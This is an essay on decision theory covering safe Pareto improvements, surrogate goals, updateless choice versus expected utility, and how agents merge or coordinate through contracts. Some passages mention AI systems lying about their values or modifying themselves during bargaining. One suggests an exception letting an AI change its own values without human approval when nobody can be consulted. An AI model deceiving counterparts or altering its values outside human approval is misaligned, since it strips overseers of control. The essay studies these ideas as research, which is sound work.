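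Parties may be unable to reach an ordinary compromise because they disagree about what would happen without it. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that two drivers may each expect to go straight while the other swerves. Each expects the best possible payoff, and no agreement can give it to both. Even drivers who doubt that the other will swerve have an incentive to pretend to be confident.

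Their solution is to replace the game with a better one that has the same strategic structure. In their example, the payoffs of Chicken are −9 each for a crash, 5 and 1 if one driver goes straight, and 3 each if both swerve. Driver 2 can also concede, which gives driver 1 8 and driver 2 nothing. Driver 2 would never concede voluntarily, because swerving is always better. The drivers agree to write their moves on paper and let the written moves determine what they actually do. If driver 1 writes "straight" and driver 2 writes "swerve", driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays over 3 of the 8, so they get 5 and 3. With similar rules for the other cases, every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

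| Written moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Driver 1 straight, driver 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Driver 1 swerves, driver 2 straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each driver's payoffs have changed only in scale and starting point, so the drivers have no reason to play differently. The new game is at least as good for each driver, whatever that driver expected to happen in the original.

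No safe improvement is possible in the simpler game of Chicken used earlier if the drivers can't make payments. Every outcome except the crash is already efficient, so a driver's payoffs of 1, 3 and 4 have to stay the same, and any change of scale that preserves them also keeps the crash payoff at 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between players make safe improvements possible in many more games. If an outside party can also take bets on the result, safe improvements exist under very mild assumptions in almost every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

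A surrogate goal protects against threats in a similar way. An agent that fears a threat to something valuable also starts to care about something otherwise unimportant, and responds identically to threats against either. For example, someone might start to care about losing a painted stone as much as losing a house. A blackmailer can then threaten the stone and expect the same concessions, and if the blackmailer carries out the threat, the house survives. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains that this works only if the new goal is credible, but unlike refusing to give in to any threat, it doesn't harm the other side.

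### When agents would accept a safe improvement

An arrangement that leaves everyone at least as well off can still be one that an agent refuses, if it fears that accepting will encourage others to bargain harder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem with programs that renegotiate. Each has a default program and works as follows:

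1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, propose one that leaves neither player worse off.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

Suppose two assistants are arranging a meeting between their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both clients get nothing. When each assistant insists by default on its client's favourite slot, renegotiation can lead them to agree on slot 3.

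DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers some renegotiating program to its default under these conditions:

- The players know all the payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can rely on the programs to read each other's code and finish running.
- Each player maximises expected utility by its own beliefs about the other's program, which may be mistaken.
- Each is certain that the other won't punish renegotiation. If the programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, the other program treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
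- When renegotiating makes no difference to a player's expected utility, the player chooses to renegotiate.

A further theorem addresses the problem that players might propose different improvements. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least as far as the outcome in which every player gets her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. That payoff is 1 for each client in the scheduling example and for each driver in the earlier Chicken game.

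The Chicken game suggests why this level is acceptable. Suppose driver A intends to go straight and offers to replace a crash with an outcome worth 3 to each driver. Driver B would then get 3 by going straight and only 1 by swerving, so B would have a reason to stop swerving, and A could lose the chance of getting 4. If the replacement is worth 1 to each driver, B gets 1 whether B swerves or goes straight. The drivers could produce this value with a lottery in which both swerve one time in three and otherwise crash.

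The low fallback does not make the drivers cooperate. If both count on it, going straight pays 4 if the other driver swerves and 1 if not, while swerving pays 3 or 1, so both may go straight and get 1. Without the fallback, fear of a crash might have led both to swerve and get 3. A safe improvement helps for any fixed pair of strategies, but the parties may choose more aggressive strategies because they expect it to protect them.

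The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same whether or not the other party takes part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other party would not take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that no fallback was available, meets the first condition but not the second. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence and their assumptions about beliefs are enough. Whether agents need foreknowledge independence in other settings is an open question.

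According to the agenda, some of those assumptions may not hold. If one agent can announce its commitment first, the players no longer choose independently, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still work. An agent might also punish everyone who uses safe improvements, without examining each program closely. Outside a program game, agents may be unable to verify how another agent would have behaved if they had refused to take part.

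An agent that makes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal can choose reckless demands, because it knows that any threats will target something it does not yet care about. According to the agenda, surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. The agenda includes plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe improvements later, and to look for ways developers might accidentally rule out such improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted.

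## What the framing adds to expected utility maximisation

Expected utility maximisation can handle some contracts, since most results about commitments and safe improvements assume players who maximise expected utility. An agent might treat a contract as one more option, estimate the value of joining, and join if that is best. If so, Nesov's account of agents would only describe the same calculation in new terms. But Nesov has also argued that an updateless agent has no reason to maximise expected utility.

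### A single decision

Nesov made the argument in a comment on *You're Not One "You"*, a post that retells counterfactual mugging with more people. Alice accepts a coin toss on behalf of Bob and Clare. Bob wins $2 on heads if an accurate predictor expects Clare to pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about both of them, so she wants Clare to pay, because together they then gain 50 cents on average. But Bob and Clare each care only about themselves, so Clare has no reason to pay once the coin lands tails. The post suggests that one person before the toss, after heads and after tails may be related as Alice, Bob and Clare are. Supporters of updateless choice reply that people who pay earn more on average. However, that average is calculated from Alice's position, and the dispute is about whose position to judge from.

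Nesov instead places the main conflict between updatelessness and expected utility. The usual case for expected utility relies on coherence between decisions. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea has made three choices that don't fit together. An updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, and everything it does later carries out that policy. Paying Omega $100 for nothing contradicts the agent's values only if the payment is a separate decision. Since the agent has no other decisions for its choice of policy to be coherent with, Nesov sees no reason for its preferences to take the form of expected utility.

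*A simple toy coherence theorem* illustrates why several choices reveal more about an agent's values than one. It reconstructs the agent's values from its choices at many starting points, and leaves two groups of states unranked relative to each other if the agent never chooses between them. With a single starting point, the reconstruction would show only that the agent values what it chose at least as much as the alternatives.

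Nesov did not reject expected utility outright, because pure updatelessness lacks some kind of coherence that seemed important to Nesov. Each view therefore has a serious gap. In 2022, Garrabrant went further and called expected utility maximisation a mistake. Every argument he knew for it assumed that after an observation, an agent stops caring about the worlds in which it would have observed something different.

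### A couple who want to be fair

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) connects Garrabrant's remark to a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out whatever plan it made in advance and considers only what is still possible when it makes each choice. Independence is the condition that mixing two options with the same third lottery never reverses their order. An updateless agent carries out its plans but also considers possibilities that are now closed, so Hammond's theorem doesn't apply to it.

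Garrabrant's example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who have an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which Bob would love. Without the offer, they will move to Boston or Atlanta. The utilities used here are invented. Boston is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, Atlanta 2 and 1, and California 1 and 5. To be fair to each other, they choose the plan that maximises the product of their expected utilities.

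| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer possible: Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No offer possible: Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.04 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only possibilities, but prefers Atlanta once both plans include the same chance of California. These preferences violate independence and look easy to exploit. Before hearing about the California job, the couple would pay a little to make Atlanta their second choice. If the offer falls through and they then choose afresh between the two remaining cities, they would pay to switch back to Boston. An updateless couple would refuse the second trade and move to Atlanta.

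Economists had this debate earlier. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, report Mark Machina's objection that such exploitation arguments are circular, because they assume that an agent should look only at what is still possible, which is itself a form of independence. The philosopher Gustafsson defends that assumption, arguing that an agent has no reason to reject an option because of something it could have chosen earlier. On his view, once the offer has fallen through, Bob's former chance of California is no reason to live in Atlanta. The dispute over counterfactual mugging is the same, so anyone who thinks that Omega should get the $100 has less reason to accept independence.

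### Whether the theorem needs several decisions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences among lotteries, not sequences of choices. Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* separates the familiar argument into two steps. First, the theorem establishes that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility violates one of its conditions. Second, a further argument must show that violating a condition leads to sequences of choices with a sure loss. Nesov's objection applies only to the second step. An agent whose ranking of lotteries meets the four conditions acts as an expected utility maximiser even if it chooses only once.

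Nesov replied that most of this ranking would be hypothetical. Asking whether an updateless agent ranks lotteries coherently means asking what it would choose if most policies became unavailable just before it decided, which never happens. Nesov is right that we learn very little from a single choice. Any single choice is consistent with maximising expected utility, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every policy optimal. But this also means the argument can't show that an updateless agent does anything other than maximise expected utility. Anyone who designs such an agent also has to specify how it should rank policies before knowing which ones will be available.

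Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, defends the independence axiom for an agent that chooses once. She imagines a genie that picks one giant lookup table stating what to do in every possible situation. If one result of an experiment would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other result would make it look no worse, then the plan should already look better. According to Fallenstein, this is equivalent to independence, and it requires no second decision.

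*On The Independence Axiom* accepts this argument for the genie, but not for an agent that has to live through its decisions one at a time. Nesov can't use that reply, because Nesov's argument starts with an agent that chooses a complete plan once. Garrabrant's couple could deny Fallenstein's principle. Fallenstein would say that if they care about fairness, their outcomes should include it, so that "Atlanta after a good chance of California" differs from plain "Atlanta". The couple then satisfies independence, but *On The Independence Axiom* observes that if any outcome can be redescribed this way, no behaviour could violate independence.

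Counterfactual mugging does not violate independence, although it may appear to. After tails, keeping the $100 is better than paying it, yet the policy of paying is better overall. Independence would forbid this only if both policies led to the same result after heads, but Omega then gives $10,000 only to people who would have paid after tails.

### Utility over policies

Standard updateless theories already maximise expected utility, and do so over policies. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For a policy f, let M(f, E) be the probability that the world runs in way E if the agent adopts f, and let U(E) be the utility of E. Then

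EU(f) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the policy with the highest EU before it receives any input, and then looks up its action.

This procedure doesn't require ranking policies by expected utility. Garrabrant noted that an updateless agent could use any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and adopt the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. Dai was already worried about independence while developing updateless decision theory. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, published two months before the theory, Dai argued that the axiom doesn't seem to make sense when someone is unsure which of several copies they are. When chance decides between the parts of a mixture, only one of them happens, but when the parts are what different copies receive, they all happen, and someone may care how they fit together. Nesov suggested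 in the comments that the problem extends to other kinds of uncertainty.

The general version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* can accommodate such concerns because the agent's utility function applies to a whole list of histories, one for each program that might describe the world. This function separates into a probability and a utility for each program only if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. Garrabrant's couple would fit the general version, with a utility of 5.04 for "California if offered, otherwise Atlanta" and 4.6 for "California if offered, otherwise Boston". But those utilities already include the 80% chance of an offer, so the couple would need different utilities if the chance were different, and the formula no longer separates their beliefs from their values.

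Expected utility can therefore accommodate updateless choice, and Demski and colleagues assume it in their results on agents that trust their later selves. Nesov's argument weakens the claim that every rational agent must have a utility function, but it gives no positive reason to describe agents by the computations they follow.

### What joining a contract is worth

A calculation of when a contract pays gives a more direct test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose P can join an assurance contract whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. Q is a member with probability p and otherwise defects. Joining gives P

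2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

If P stays out, Q defects in either case, so P can get at most 1. Joining is better whenever p is above 0, or above c if joining reduces P's payoff by c. If a fraction e of apparent members cheat by defecting against honest members, P's expected payoff from joining is 1 + p(1 − 2e), which is still more than 1 as long as fewer than half of them cheat.

A promise to cooperate unconditionally is much harder to justify. Let a be the probability that Q cooperates if P binds itself to cooperate, and b the probability that Q cooperates if P defects. Cooperating yields 2a, and defecting yields 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b. Binding pays only if

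a − b > 1/2.

P's promise has to raise the chance that Q cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. A partner who matches P's move 90% of the time meets this condition, since a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, but a stranger who never learns of the promise and reasons very differently from P does not.

The same threshold applies to R, the small shared computation in Nesov's account, but the quantity that must exceed one half depends on whether R or P is choosing. In the following example, which is not Nesov's, Q follows R with probability 0.8 and otherwise defects. A follower gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 on average if R returns "cooperate", and 1 if R returns "defect". To give its followers the higher average payoff, R should return "cooperate" whenever Q follows it with a probability above 0.5. But if R returns "cooperate" and P assumes that Q will follow R with probability 0.8 whatever P does, P expects 2.6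 from defecting and only 1.6 from following R. P should follow R only if doing so raises the probability that Q follows it by more than 0.5.

Both calculations maximise expected utility, but they disagree because one varies R's result and the other varies whether P obeys R. The contract account makes this difference explicit but doesn't determine which calculation P should use. An agent that is certain to follow R can leave the matter to R, but one still deciding whether to follow R needs to know how its own decision is linked to Q's.

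### Where the inputs come from

The formula 1 + p takes the probability, the contract and the payoffs as given, but an agent uncertain about the results of computations needs a way to assign p. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" and described the use of expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. In 2026, Dai wrote that the problem was, to Dai's knowledge, still open.

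A logical inductor can assign a probability to "Q joins", but its guarantees don't cover the probability it assigns on the day P has to act. Q may also be estimating whether P will join. Suppose joining lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1. If each expects the other to join with probability 0.05, both stay out, and if each expects 0.9, both join. Either pair of expectations leads to behaviour that seems to confirm it, so maximising expected utility doesn't determine which pair the agents should start with.

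A puzzle that Dai posed under *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows how easily an agent can pass this problem on to someone else. Omega asks two people to each design an AI system. The systems will face Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and finally a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden. Each designer's utility is their own system's total score. Dai thought that people who would defect themselves should make their systems defect too, even if this meant adding an exception to an updateless procedure. To avoid such exceptions, Dai considered the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", under which the system returns whatever its creator would have written down for that input, given unlimited time. But the creator would then have to estimate what the other creator would write.

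The list of contracts is also an input. If contract A would gain P 4 and Q follows it with probability 0.3, while contract B would gain P 3 and Q follows it with probability 0.6, then A is worth 1.2 and B is worth 1.8, so a maximiser picks B. It can't consider a contract that isn't on its list, and strangers may have different lists. Nesov's suggestion that agents search for contracts among simple programs concerns how they form these lists, but it is still only a suggestion.

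Dollar payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma only if dollars measure utility, as Schwarz points out in a blog post on repeated dilemmas. If the payoffs above are in dollars and each player values a dollar for the other at more than 50 cents of their own, each does best by cooperating whatever the other does, and they need no contract. If they care less about each other, an adjudicator has to weigh P's interests against Q's, using weights that neither player's utility function contains.

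### Combining two utility maximisers

Ngo's 2025 essay on coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a group of smaller agents, led to a long dispute about the weights given to the smaller agents' utility functions. The standard answer, from the economist John Harsanyi, is that if several expected utility maximisers combine into one, then under assumptions that seem reasonable, the new agent's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs.

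Ngo finds expected utility maximisation too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that gives one person's utility more weight hands that person all the cake. With equal weights, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny incentive could make it give everything to either of them. Tossing a coin would be fair, but an expected utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a coin toss between two options to both of them, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two options' utilities, which can't exceed the larger one. Whoever lost the toss would also have a strong reason to back out.

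One commenter replied that Ngo had not taken Alice's preferences seriously. If she values cake in proportion to its quantity, she should welcome slightly more than twice as much cake in half the cases and none in the rest. A combined agent could give the cake to whichever person is easier to supply, and both would expect to gain. If each extra piece of cake is worth less than the last, maximising a weighted average of their utilities splits the cake. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give each half of the cake, and weighting Alice twice as heavily gives her four fifths.

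Another commenter generalised the objection. Two AI systems that merge should want a deal that can't be improved for one without harming the other. They can get this by merging into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, except where they have to toss a coin between several such deals. Ngo answered that they may be unable to build such an agent. Similarly, two people who marry could avoid all inconsistent decisions if one of them decided everything and took the other's interests into account. The other would refuse because nothing would hold the one in charge to the agreement, so people accept some inefficiency in order to keep some power.

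A commenter proposed that two AI systems could create a merged agent they both trusted by jointly supervising its construction and then handing over all their resources to it. Ngo thought this would work only if the systems' utilities were written explicitly in their code, which is not true of a neural network that nobody can interpret. The systems might also lie about what they want, and one that claims it will be very angry without cake could even modify itself to make the claim true. The commenter suggested that each side could infer the other's real values from its history, or that both could agree to reveal how they work. Ngo doubted that inference would succeed, because an agent can devote as much intelligence to deception as its counterpart can to detecting it.

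Ngo came to think that merging depends more on having legible goals than on maximising expected utility. A company that pursues shareholder value is relatively easy to merge with another, and royal marriages could unite countries because a dynasty's interests were much simpler than those of its people. Nesov's preference for small, legible contracts fits this view, because a combined utility function has to cover every outcome, while R only has to settle the matter that P and Q delegate to it. But the commenters are right that if both parties can inspect and verify each other, an agent with combined utilities captures all the available gains, and R adds nothing.

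A suggestion in the same discussion makes the contrast between aggregating beliefs and aggregating values less sharp. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, each event has a probability and a second measure, which the commenter called "shouldness". The event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive events, where A has probability 0.2 and shouldness 0.4, and B has probability 0.6 and shouldness 0.3. Their utilities are 2 and 0.5. The event "A or B" then has a utility of 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, the average of 2 and 0.5 weighted by probability. A group of agents might therefore run the same kind of market for each measure. But nothing outside the group could settle bets about shouldness, and the agents' different priors would be as hard to compare as their values.

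### Learning how much to demand

In the learning-theoretic programme, Vanessa Kosoy tries to explain coordination without a merged agent or a shared R. Kosoy thinks the intuition behind updateless decision theory is largely correct, and that progress in learning theory supports it. The programme uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses, each of which can contain many probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns one probability to each event. The agent looks for a policy that guarantees a good result under all the distributions in a hypothesis. It starts with the most optimistic hypothesis and moves to less optimistic ones until it finds one consistent with what it observes.

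When several such agents meet, each starts by demanding its best possible payoff, then gradually lowers its demand. Once some group of them can guarantee what its members demand, that group fixes its strategy, and the others keep lowering their demands. In a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with invented rates, P and Q both start by demanding 3. If they lower their demands at the same speed, the demands become compatible at 2 each, and both cooperate. If Q lowers its demand twice as fast, the demands become compatible when P demands 2.25 and Q demands 1.5. Q then always cooperates, and P defects a quarter of the time. If Q lowers its demand more than four times as fast, it reaches 1 before the demands become compatible. Q can guarantee 1 by defecting, so it defects, and P ends up defecting too.

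According to Kosoy, every agent ends up with at least what it could have guaranteed alone, and two sufficiently similar agents reach an outcome that neither could improve without harming the other. With three or more players, even identical agents may fail to reach such an outcome, because different groups can form. Kosoy expects three identical agents to cooperate fully in a three-player dilemma that Dai posed, but if one instead lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it may defect while they cooperate.

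This analysis corrects some earlier claims, which Kosoy admitted were wrong and attributed to being too eager to share a half-baked idea. Dai found parts of the analysis plausible but was reluctant to rely on such an early approach, and wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior. Kosoy considers priors subjective. On this view, there may be a right class of priors, all within a constant factor of each other, but no single prior is correct because each does well in the worlds to which it assigns high probability.

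This programme keeps utility functions and aims at provable guarantees, so mathematicians could detect some of its failures. Nesov's account has no counterpart to the rates at which P and Q lower their demands. But Kosoy's agents coordinate well because they learn at similar speeds, whereas R is supposed to coordinate agents that have almost nothing in common.

### Advice about keeping commitments

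Another way to resolve the conflict between updatelessness and the standard model is to say that they answer different questions, because updateless advice is about keeping commitments and ordinary decision theory is about choice. Everyone agrees that someone who can bind herself in advance to ignore a predictor's blackmail should do so, because the predictor will then leave her alone. She could also resolve, once and for all, to act in whatever way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. She would then follow updateless advice without having to believe that she can influence the past.

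The view makes it easier to understand an extreme example, slightly adapted here from William MacAskill. A person must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right one will cover her home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases put a bomb in the left box if it expected her to take the right one, and put nothing there otherwise. She sees a bomb. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, since a disposition to take it almost always avoids both the bomb and the cleaning. This seems absurd as advice about what is best now, but it is at least intelligible as a description of someone who keeps a commitment that has turned out terribly.

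The academic dispute has a similar structure. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by Schwarz, considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational because it always brings $1,000 more than taking one, but grants that almost everyone who does so leaves with only $1,000. Defenders of functional decision theory judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. Both sides can be right if the defenders are recommending a disposition and Schwarz is assessing an act.

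Contracts fit the commitment reading well, since an agent that follows R binds itself to a result before knowing it. The reading also avoids Nesov's argument about coherence, because an agent can maximise expected utility when it makes a commitment and then keep it. But it works less well for commitments that an agent never had a chance to make. Nobody considers Omega's offer about a digit of pi before hearing of it, so "what I would have committed to" again requires a choice of prior. A commitment to one's own earlier self is also no evidence that a stranger follows the same contract, so P can follow R perfectly and still be exploited by Q.

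### What the framing would have to rule out

In the reconstructed notation, an action is a function f of an observation and the results of some computations. Every possible program fits this form, including one that maximises expected utility, so the notation predicts nothing until someone restricts f or the computations it uses. Expected utility has a similar weakness if outcomes can include anything an agent might care about. But in applications, economists usually define outcomes as sums of money or amounts of goods, and can then find people who violate the theory.

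Nesov's account improves the description of some cases. It treats a norm, a forecast, an ignorant earlier self and an agreement with a stranger as computations that an agent may allow to influence it. It also separates the agent's decision to follow a computation from the computation's own decision. These two decisions had different answers in the calculation with R. A careful utility maximiser could make both calculations, but someone who modelled only P's actions could easily miss the difference.

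The account has not yet produced a theorem of its own. One could fix a class of contracts and a rule for how much influence agents give them, then prove when strangers who use the rule will settle on the same contract. The account could also predict observed behaviour. If two otherwise unrelated agents both follow R, a change to R should alter their actions in the same way, even if neither learns anything new about the other. A model in which each agent responds only to its beliefs about the other would not predict this joint change.
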